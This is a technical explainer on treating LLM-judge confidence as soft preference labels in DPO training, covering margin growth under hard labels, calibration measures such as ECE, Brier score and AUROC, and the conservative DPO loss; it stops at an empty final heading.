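# Judge confidence as soft preference labels in offline preference optimization

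## What is a soft preference label, and what does DPO lose without one?

A soft preference label is an estimated probability that the first of two responses to a prompt is preferable to the second. For example, p̂ = 0.7 means that the first response has an estimated 70% chance of being preferred. A hard label records only which response won. Both kinds of label are used in preference optimization, a late stage of language model training in which a model learns from comparisons between responses rather than from examples of ideal ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a popular method for this stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses hard labels in its standard form.

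Each record in the training data holds a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label marking the preferred response. In the early datasets, people chose between the responses. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, which the original DPO experiments used, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a human's choice between them. Human choices are slow and expensive to gather, so many later datasets rely on a judge, a model that compares or scores responses. A judge may be a general language model prompted for the task, a model fine-tuned for judging, or a reward model that gives each response a single score. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the UltraFeedback dataset was built by having several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 pick the winner and the loser.

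Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate their own models, so they checked how well it could stand in for human raters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 agreed with human raters in 67% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the prompt and on the models that wrote the summaries. Human raters agreed with each other in 65% of comparisons when the two models were well matched and in 87% when one was clearly weaker. A dataset that records only the winner of each comparison omits this difference in agreement.

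DPO is an offline method. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "offline" to mean training on a dataset that gains no new samples from the model being trained. The judge therefore labels the data once, before training begins. Anything it outputs beyond the winner, such as a probability or a pair of scores, is useful for training only if it is stored in the dataset.

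### The derivation of DPO

The derivation starts from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model, or policy, to earn a high reward. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, π for the policy, and π_ref for the reference model, the frozen model from which training starts. RLHF maximises

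(average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because an unpenalized policy tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the KL term, the best policy gives probability 1 to the single highest-reward response and ignores minority preferences.

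The objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. That sum is very expensive to estimate for a language model, but the derivation does not need it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

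r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · { log [π_r(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − log [π_r(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] }.

The quantity in braces is the log-ratio difference. It measures, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the first response than of the second, relative to the reference model. For any policy, β times this difference is the implicit margin h, the reward gap implied by the policy. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so h is 0 for every pair.

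DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which y₁ wins against y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.85 gives about 0.7, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Replacing the reward gap with h gives the policy's predicted preference probability, σ(h), and DPO trains the policy by maximum likelihood. When y₁ is the recorded winner, the loss for the pair is −log σ(h). Training needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

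The Bradley–Terry model limits which preferences DPO can represent. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) lists two approximations behind RLHF: that single-response rewards can replace pairwise preferences, and that a reward model generalises to the new responses the policy produces. DPO avoids the second but keeps the first. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that preferences can violate the first even when they rank all responses consistently, because reward differences must sum to zero around any three responses. Suppose a judge gives A a 0.7 chance of beating B, B a 0.7 chance of beating C, and A a 0.7 chance of beating C. These preferences rank the responses A, B, C with no cycle, but under the Bradley–Terry model the first two probabilities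 force the third to be about 0.84, and a larger policy does not remove the conflict.

### Why a single hard label leads to an infinite margin

Wills and colleagues prove that the DPO loss over the whole distribution of prompts, responses and labels is lowest when h equals the log-odds of the preference, log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the true probability that y₁ wins. The proof assumes a predictor free of the Bradley–Terry restriction. The log-odds are finite unless p is 1 or 0. If ten raters judged one pair and seven chose y₁, their ten hard labels would together pull h towards log (0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, so DPO would learn the strength of the preference without a soft label.

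But most datasets have only one label per pair, so y₁'s observed frequency of winning is 1 and the log-odds are infinite. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which every response appears in only one pair and the policy can set the probability of each response freely. They prove that, for any β above zero, every policy that minimises the DPO loss makes the winner infinitely more probable than the loser, relative to the reference model. The loser's probability goes to zero, but the winner's can be tiny as long as it stays above zero.

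The coefficient β does not prevent this, because in the DPO loss it only multiplies the log-ratio difference. With a larger β, a smaller drift produces the same h, so the gradient fades sooner, but no finite h is a minimum. Fisch and colleagues say that β limits how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but does not change that solution. In RLHF, the reward model also regularises the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' diagnosis that DPO leaves out the reward model and may therefore converge to a policy that gives the same response every time. Tang and colleagues also note that the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's own responses, while an offline loss restrains the policy only on responses in the dataset.

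It is less clear how closely real training runs follow the theorem. A neural network shares its parameters across pairs, so contradictory labels on similar prompts can partly average out, as repeated votes on one pair would, and training stops long before the loss reaches its limit. Fisch and colleagues think their assumptions are closer to practice than they look, since a policy has billions of parameters and a dataset has one or a few annotations per pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) offers some indirect evidence. It reports marked declines in commonsense and mathematics scores after DPO training on Anthropic's dialogues, which it attributes to a failure of KL regularisation. But the same declines appeared under identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. IPO's squared loss has a finite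 target for the log-ratio difference, so infinite margins cannot be the whole cause. IPO also doesn't use confidence, since its target is the same for every pair.

A running example makes the behaviour of plain DPO concrete. There is one pair, the judge's soft label is p̂ = 0.7, β is 0.1, and training starts at h = 0. Plain DPO discards the 0.7 and keeps the win. The gradient of its loss is

−β · (1 − σ(h)) · [∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x)],

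so each training step raises the winner relative to the loser by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(h). The table below follows this factor as the margin grows. The last column gives the average loss on fresh judgements of the same pair, on the assumption that y₁ would win 70% of them.

| Implicit margin h | Log-ratio difference (nats) | Gradient factor 1 − σ(h) | Loss on the recorded label | Average loss on fresh judgements |
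|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 2.20 | 22 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 4.60 | 46 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The loss on the recorded label keeps falling as the margin h grows, and the gradient factor reaches zero only at an infinite margin. The loss on fresh judgements is lowest at h ≈ 0.85, where the odds of y₁ against y₂ are already about 4,800 times higher than in the reference model. By h ≈ 1.8 this loss is back at its starting value, and beyond that the policy predicts preferences on this pair worse than it did before training. If the judge had given the same pair 0.99, plain DPO would have followed the same path, because the hard label would have been the same.

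Even with a finite margin, both responses can lose probability while the gap between them widens, because h fixes only the gap. *DPO-Shift* compared models before and after DPO and found that both chosen and rejected responses had become much less likely, on training and test data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement" and examine where the lost probability goes. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a larger experiment, preference training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations. A soft label alone does not fix this, although a judge probably gives many of these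 pairs a value near 0.5.

### Four meanings of 0.7

The number in the running example can describe at least four different situations, and they call for different treatment in training.

Annotators may disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose ten people read two condolence letters, and seven prefer the warmer one while three prefer the more restrained one. Asking more people would only measure the split more exactly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, obtained for instance by averaging several raters' votes. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO-style methods for treating such divided preferences as deterministic. In such cases the share of votes is a sensible target for σ(h), but with ten voters it is a rough one, with a standard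 error of about 0.14.

The judge may be unsure about a question that has a definite answer. For example, if two responses give different years for the signing of a treaty, a judge that can't look up the date might give the first a 0.7 probability of being better. A rater who knew the date would give it 1 or 0. The 0.7 reflects the judge's lack of knowledge, and a policy trained to match it would learn the judge's uncertainty. It makes more sense to give the pair less weight, consult a better judge, or use a training method that allows for error in the judge's probability.

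Readers may agree on which response is better even when the gap in quality is small. If two essays differ by one misplaced comma, every careful reader slightly prefers the clean one, so a vote would be close to unanimous. A reward model might score the essays 0.85 apart, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a 0.7 probability that a reader prefers the clean one. In that model a small gap implies a divided vote, which is wrong here. It is better to use the score gap directly, as a margin for h to match.

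Finally, the label may be wrong. If raters click the wrong button, or a script swaps the two responses, in 30% of records, a recorded winner is the true one with probability 0.7, but the underlying preference may still be overwhelming. The appropriate treatment is to estimate the flip rate ε, here 0.3, and correct the loss for errors at that rate without changing the strength of the preference.

A real label can reflect both the true preference probability and labeling noise. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives the expected soft label as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the true preference probability and ε is the fraction of labels flipped. A true preference of 0.9 with 25% of labels flipped and a true preference of 0.7 with no flips both give 0.7, so the two cases are indistinguishable from the label alone. A label of p̂ = 0.5 is also ambiguous,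 because it could mean that the two responses are equally good, as the paper interprets it, or that the judge has no information about the pair.

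## How is a judge's confidence obtained, and how is its calibration measured?

Most judges give a verdict, so whoever builds the dataset must choose how to turn the judge's output into a probability p̂. The five common methods can give quite different values for the same pair of responses, and none guarantees that p̂ is correct. A judge is calibrated when its probabilities match how often people prefer the first response. For example, people should prefer the first response in about 70% of the pairs to which the judge gives 0.7. Measuring calibration therefore requires human labels.

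### Five ways to obtain a soft label

| Method | Formula for p̂ | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)], where s₁ and s₂ are the log-probabilities of the answers "first" and "second" | One run, with access to log-probabilities |
| Repeated sampling | k / m, where y₁ wins k of m runs | m runs |
| Stated confidence | c if the judge picks y₁, 1 − c if it picks y₂ | One run and a few extra tokens |
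| Reward margin | σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses | Two scoring runs, one per response |
| Agreement among judges | Average of the verdicts (1 or 0) or probabilities of K judges | At least K runs |

**Token probabilities.** In the experiments in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, the prompt showed the judge both responses and asked for the better one. The label came from the log-probabilities of the tokens "(1)" and "(2)". If these are −0.40 and −1.25, normalizing over the two tokens gives a label of 0.70 in favor of response (1). This ignores any probability the judge puts on other tokens.

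The usual failure is overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five open models on tasks with known answers. Confidence tended to sit near 0 or near 1, with a sharp jump between them, which the paper attributes to reinforcement learning late in training. Soft labels from such a judge are almost hard labels. In the geometric-averaging experiments, labels on popular preference datasets clustered between 0.95 and 1.0. The pairs may have been easy or the judge may have been overconfident, and a histogram of the labels can't show which.

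Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured confidence by repeated sampling. They ran each judge ten times per pair and counted the votes. Ten runs give confidence only in steps of 0.1, with the same sampling error as ten human voters. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They set it to 0.7, at which a judge that gives y₁ a token probability of 0.70 would pick it in about 77% of runs. The runs measure only how much the judge's output varies, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.0.

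**Stated confidence.** The judge can include a confidence level in its written output, or answer a direct question about the probability that y₁ is better. This works with any model that returns text, even if its log-probabilities are unavailable. But the stated confidence may correlate only weakly with whether the verdict is right.

**Reward margin.** A reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect the scores. The sigmoid formula assumes the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Ratings from 1 to 10 are not, so a two-point gap could correspond to a probability of 0.6 or 0.95. Even a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can have inflated margins if each training pair has one hard label, for the same reason that DPO's margins grow without limit.

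Coarse scores cause another problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave equal scores in 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates. The sigmoid turns each of these ties into a soft label of 0.5, which often hides a preference that a direct comparison would reveal. When GPT-5 directly compared tied pairs whose reference scores in the dataset differed, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with 78.5% accuracy.

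Part of the lost information can also be recovered from the ratings. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) averaged all possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of recording the most likely score. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response, GPT-4o's most likely scores on a nine-point scale tied in 17% of pairs. The averaged scores identified the better response in 72% of those ties.

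Confidence can be estimated from agreement, either among several judges or among annotators simulated by one model. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested an existing version of the simulated approach, which prompts one model to act as five annotators, each guided by different examples. Agreement is informative only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If all five prefer longer answers, they may vote unanimously for a longer but worse response.

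### Averaging over the two orders

Judges that see both responses in one prompt often favour a position. Suppose a judge gives y₁ a 0.9 chance of being better when y₁ comes first, and 0.5 when it comes second. The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders and average:

p̂ = (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7.

Averaging the judge's confidence over both response orders doubles the number of judge calls and makes the label independent of the order. If a judge always gives 0.9 to the first response, the averaged label is 0.5, which is right for a judge with no information about quality.

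However, the judge did not give 0.7 in either order, and 0.7 need not match the share of people who would prefer y₁. The result also depends on whether probabilities or log-odds are averaged. The judge's log-odds for y₁ are 2.2 in one order and 0 in the other. If appearing first adds a fixed amount to a response's log-odds, the estimate without the position effect is the midpoint, 1.1, or a probability of 0.75. Averaging also hides the disagreement between the two orders. A judge that gave 0.7 in both would produce the same label, so it is worth storing both numbers. Averaging does not remove biases towards long answers or a certain style, because they favour the same response in both orders.

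Averaging the probabilities is better than averaging the verdicts. If the judge gives y₁ a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the two verdicts cancel out, but the average of 0.6 still favours y₁. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, in a setup that allowed ties. Combining the two distributions before choosing a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

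### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram is the most direct check of calibration. It groups the judge's verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and plots the share of verdicts in each bin that match the human label against the bin's average confidence. For a calibrated judge, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

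ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (c − o)², where c is the confidence in the verdict and o is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. If a verdict is right with probability p, the expected score is lowest when c = p, so a judge can't improve its score by exaggerating.

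Three invented judges show why accuracy alone is insufficient. Each gets 750 of the same 1,000 pairs right. The last column gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
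|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.9 on 500 pairs (450 right), 0.6 on 500 pairs (300 right) | 75% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 on every pair | 75% | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| Constant | 0.75 on every pair | 75% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

All three judges would produce equally accurate hard labels. The overconfident judge's soft labels imply a reward gap of 4.6 on every pair, but its accuracy supports an average of only 1.1. The constant judge has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is the same on easy and hard pairs, so its soft labels contain no more information than hard labels and a single overall error rate. The Brier score, unlike ECE, distinguishes the constant judge from the graded one.

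Measured calibration also depends on how the benchmark defines the correct label. Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers in which several people judged each comparison. Their votes were unanimous in only 1,132 of the 1,814 comparisons. Some benchmarks keep just one winner per pair or drop the pairs on which people disagree. Dropping those pairs means that a judge gets no credit for correctly predicting the disagreement. Wang and colleagues instead measured squared error against the average human vote, which suits soft labels better when the aim is to represent disagreement. When a question has a definite answer, the judge's confidence should be compared with that answer.

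### Recalibrating on human labels

If the judge is miscalibrated, a modest set of human-labelled pairs can correct its probabilities without retraining it. These pairs must resemble the ones the judge will label and must stay out of the policy's training data.

Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a single number T:

p̂_new = σ( log [p̂ / (1 − p̂)] / T ).

T is fitted to the labelled pairs, usually by minimising the prediction loss. A T above 1 pulls all labels towards 0.5. For the overconfident judge in the table, T ≈ 4.2 turns 0.99 into 0.75. This T is unrelated to the sampling temperature, although both rescale log-odds. The method needs few labelled pairs because it fits only one number. It never changes which response the judge prefers, and it can't correct a judge that is overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others with the same p̂.

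Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function from the judge's probabilities to the observed frequencies, requiring only that the function never decreases. Suppose equally many pairs have labels of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and people prefer the first response in 55%, 70% and 64% of them. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and both 0.7 and 0.8 become 0.67. This can correct a curve of almost any rising shape, but small samples produce arbitrary steps, and merging removes distinctions between pairs. The fit should include every pair in both orientations, because otherwise the corrected probabilities of y₁ and y₂ may not add up to 1.

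*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison in which isotonic regression best matched the distribution of human labels. For ratings, the paper proposes a different correction, which matches each quantile of the judge's scores to the same quantile of human scores. Matching two distributions is a weaker condition than calibration, because a judge could use each rating as often as people do and still give the ratings to the wrong responses.

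### How well calibrated are current judges?

Badshah and colleagues ran four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by chatbot users. They sampled 2,000 human-labelled pairs from the benchmarks, excluding ties. The ranges below cover the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
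| Token probabilities, one order | 0.09–0.24 | 0.66–0.80 |
| Stated confidence | 0.06–0.21 | 0.45–0.50 |
| Agreement between verdicts in both orders | 0.08–0.20 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Token probabilities, averaged over both orders | 0.06–0.17 | 0.69–0.82 |

Averaging over both orders gave a lower ECE than using a single order in all twelve combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, ECE fell from 0.239 to 0.143. That judge was right on about 73% of pairs, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence in a single order was about 0.97.

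Stated confidence had a lower ECE than averaging in seven of the twelve combinations, but its AUROC was no better than chance. Much like the constant judge above, it was roughly right on average but didn't show which verdicts were wrong. This complicates Landesberg's finding that the average bin error was 0.12 when the judge estimated the probability directly and 0.27 for token probabilities. The lower error favours asking for a probability, but bin error alone can't show whether the estimates separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

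Badshah and colleagues also looked for a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below 10%. On MT-Bench, the threshold accepted 25% of the verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B and 54% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The averaged probabilities are informative, but they were too weak to meet this target for about half the pairs or more.

Calibration seems to be worse on difficult factual questions. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. With stated confidence, ECE ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo, with 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ECE was higher with repeated sampling (0.47) and token probabilities (0.45). The highest values may be unreliable, because Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing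 between two responses, so the errors may have included something besides wrong choices.

These tests all use prompted language models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how well calibrated newer judges are. They also don't cover scalar reward models, for which σ(r₁ − r₂) needs a separate check against human labels.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judges write out their reasoning before naming a winner. Wang and colleagues found that this step narrowed the distribution over verdicts. When GPT-4o chose between two MT-Bench responses, the average standard deviation of its judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.331 to 0.186.

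This is probably because the judge has already picked a winner in its reasoning before it gives the verdict. The final token's probability then measures how well the verdict follows from that reasoning, but not the chance that different reasoning would have led to the opposite verdict. If seven of ten runs end with a probability of 0.99 for y₁ and three end with 0.01, each run looks almost certain, but the average is about 0.70. Computing that average takes ten full runs, and GPT-4o's results on JudgeBench suggest that repeating the judgment doesn't guarantee good calibration.

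Narrower distributions can be more accurate. GPT-4o's squared error in direct comparisons was lowest without reasoning, but reasoning reduced Llama-3.1-8B's error from 0.214 to 0.187 on RewardBench and from 0.135 to 0.126 on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues think smaller models need the reasoning to compare two responses at all, and that this benefit can outweigh the lost information about uncertainty. They tried only one reasoning prompt for each setting. For a dataset of soft labels, the best way to decide whether the judge should reason is to test both versions on held-out human labels.

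### InfAlign's calibration and the policy's calibration

The alignment method InfAlign uses "calibration" for a different property. It replaces the reward of a response with its rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt:

C(x, y) = the share of reference responses to x whose reward is at most r(x, y).

In InfAlign, a calibrated reward of 0.9 means that the response scores at least as high as 90% of the responses the reference model would produce. This makes rewards comparable across prompts with different reward scales, but it uses no human labels. A reward model that ranked every response in reverse order would have equally evenly spread values after the same transformation. A reward calibrated in this sense therefore need not give calibrated preference probabilities.

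The judge's calibration is also separate from that of the policy trained on its labels. Suppose the soft label of 0.7 in the running example is exactly right and training reaches the matching margin, h ≈ 0.85. The policy's predicted preference probability σ(h) is then calibrated. But if the reference model gave both responses the same probability, the policy would produce y₁ about 4,800 times as often as y₂, even though only 70% of people prefer y₁.

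In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe this excess as preference collapse. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is correct. Three DPO-trained models had ECEs of 0.16 to 0.20 on such questions, and temperature scaling reduced these to between 0.07 and 0.11. The authors chose the models for their poor calibration, so the figures aren't typical of DPO.

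In a controlled comparison, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks. DPO worsened the average AUROC of the model's confidence in its own answers from 0.806 to 0.785, but improved ECE from 0.163 to 0.117. They attribute the improvement in ECE to higher accuracy, which brought accuracy closer to the model's already high confidence. Supervised fine-tuning did much better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034. Neither team trained on soft preference labels, so it remains untested whether a better-calibrated judge would reduce the damage to the policy's own confidence.

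## What happens when the soft label is the target?

The most direct use of a soft label is to make it the probability that the policy should predict. Plain DPO pushes σ(h) towards 1 on every pair, as if the recorded winner were certain. Conservative DPO (cDPO) pushes it towards p̂ instead, with the loss

−p̂ log σ(h) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−h).

The first term is the plain DPO loss with y₁ as the winner, and the second is the same loss with y₂ as the winner. The soft label p̂ sets their weights. At p̂ = 1 the second term vanishes, leaving the plain DPO loss.

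### From label smoothing to conservative DPO

Label smoothing, an older technique for training classifiers, sets the target for the labelled class slightly below 1, such as 0.9, and splits the rest among the other classes. With a target of exactly 1, a classifier can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, much as plain DPO can by widening the margin. With a smoothed target, the loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin.

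Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of the original DPO paper, brought the technique to DPO in a 2023 note on noisy preferences. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive his loss from a model of labelling errors. Suppose that the labels have a flip rate of ε. The policy's predicted probability of seeing y₁ recorded as the winner is then (1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h), and exact maximum likelihood would minimise the negative logarithm of this sum. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms, so the exact loss is never larger than

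−(1 − ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(−h).

This upper bound is conservative DPO with p̂ = 1 − ε. For a single recorded win, the bound reaches its minimum at a finite h, while the exact loss keeps falling toward −log(1 − ε) as h grows. The finite margin therefore comes from using the bound, and the assumption of noisy labels alone would not produce it.

In this form, ε is one constant for the whole dataset. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) gives the same loss with a single smoothing parameter, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) still describes conservative DPO as smoothing hard labels by the noise rate. In the other form, each pair has its own p̂. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses this form and notes that earlier work had set p̂ to σ(r₁ − r₂), using rewards from a reward model.

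Standard software makes a constant smoothing value easier to use than a separate p̂ for each pair. In an older version of the *DPO Trainer* in Hugging Face's TRL training library, conservative DPO takes one smoothing value between 0 and 0.5, with a default of 0. The newer documentation mentions this setting only for two other losses, robust DPO and EXO. The data format it describes has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but no field for a probability, so training on per-pair values apparently requires custom code.

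### The gradient and the stopping point

The derivative of log σ(h) is 1 − σ(h), and the derivative of log σ(−h) is −σ(h). The derivative of the conservative DPO loss with respect to h is therefore

−p̂ · (1 − σ(h)) + (1 − p̂) · σ(h) = σ(h) − p̂.

Since h is β times the log-ratio difference, the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

−β · (p̂ − σ(h)) · [∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x)].

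Soft labels change the plain DPO gradient only by replacing 1 − σ(h) with p̂ − σ(h). Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give the equivalent result for constant smoothing, where the factor is the plain DPO factor minus ε. The bracketed term is unchanged, so the probabilities of both responses can still fall together.

The factor reaches zero when σ(h) = p̂, which means

h = log [p̂ / (1 − p̂)].

The second derivative of the loss, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. In the running example, with p̂ = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the factor starts at 0.2 and training stops at h ≈ 0.85.

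| Implicit margin h | Log-ratio difference (nats) | Plain DPO factor | Conservative DPO factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2.20 | 22 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 4.60 | 46 | 0.01 | −0.29 |

Above 0.85 the factor is negative, and each step lowers the probability of y₁ relative to y₂. If training on other pairs pushes the margin too high, training on this pair reduces it.

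The loss does not fall to zero with a soft label. For p̂ = 0.7, its minimum is 0.61, the entropy of a 70/30 choice. Any loss above this minimum is the KL divergence between the soft label and the policy's prediction. The policy can therefore fit the labels perfectly even if the training loss levels off well above zero, and raw losses are not comparable between datasets with different soft labels.

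A finite stopping point also means that β sets the final distance from the reference model, which it does not do in plain DPO. At β = 0.1, the margin of 0.85 corresponds to 8.5 nats, and the odds of y₁ against y₂ rise about 4,800 times. At β = 0.5, it corresponds to only 1.7 nats, and the odds rise about 5.4 times.

The protection is weakest for labels close to 1, where log-odds change quickly. Raising p̂ from 0.55 to 0.59 adds 0.16 to the stopping margin, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65. A label of exactly 1 has no stopping point. If nearly all of an overconfident judge's labels fall in this region, conservative DPO behaves much like plain DPO. A squared loss that matched h to the same log-odds would have the same minimum, and it would be close to the reward distillation of Fisch and colleagues.

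### Soft labels and sampled labels

Suppose we replaced the soft label with a random hard label that marks y₁ as the winner with probability p̂. The plain DPO loss would be −log σ(h) with probability p̂ and −log σ(−h) with probability 1 − p̂, and its average would be exactly the conservative DPO loss. Training on the soft label therefore uses this average directly instead of approximating it with many sampled labels.

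Sampled labels give considerably noisier gradients than soft labels. At h = 0 and p̂ = 0.7, a sampled label gives a gradient factor of +0.5 in 70% of draws and −0.5 in the other 30%. The mean is 0.2, as with the soft label, but the standard deviation is 0.46, more than twice the mean. Even at the correct margin, a sampled label still gives a factor of +0.3 or −0.7, while the soft label gives zero. If the dataset stores a single draw, further passes over the data repeat that draw, so only labels on similar pairs can average out its error.

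This argument depends on p̂ being correct. A soft label removes the noise from sampling a winner from p̂, but it doesn't correct any error in p̂ itself.

Dataset builders normally make a hard label by keeping the judge's more probable verdict rather than sampling one, so the first response, y₁, wins whenever p̂ is above 0.5. For 100 similar pairs, each with p̂ = 0.7, sampling would record about 70 wins for the first response and 30 for the second, and together these labels would pull h towards 0.85. Keeping the more probable verdict records 100 wins for the first response, which pull h upwards without limit. This changes the target from 0.7 to 1, and collecting more pairs from the same judge does not correct it.

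Human labels are closer to samples, because a different rater might have chosen the other response. Verdicts that a judge generates at a sampling temperature of 1 are also close to samples. In the geometric-averaging experiments, however, the hard labels for plain DPO came from the judge's soft labels, so those runs compare two targets and provide little evidence about the value of removing sampling noise.

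### One smoothing value for every pair

Constant smoothing stops training at a finite margin, but the margin is the same for clear and doubtful pairs. With ε = 0.1, every recorded win has a target of 0.9 and a stopping margin of 2.20. The table below compares this with a correct soft label for each pair. The last column covers a more favourable case, in which each pair has many hard labels sampled from the true preference probability p, and constant smoothing leads to σ(h) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

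| True preference p | Margin with a correct soft label | Margin with ε = 0.1, one recorded win | Margin with ε = 0.1, many sampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.20 | 2.11 |

With one recorded win per pair, the policy learns a margin eleven times too large for the first pair and less than half the correct size for the last. Tuning ε raises or lowers all the target margins together, so it can't fix both errors.

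The last column looks better because the sampled labels already contain the strength of each preference. Smoothing then shrinks the margins but keeps their order. Training on real data probably falls between the two cases, since labels on similar pairs act partly like repeated labels on one pair.

### Confidence Aware Label Smoothing

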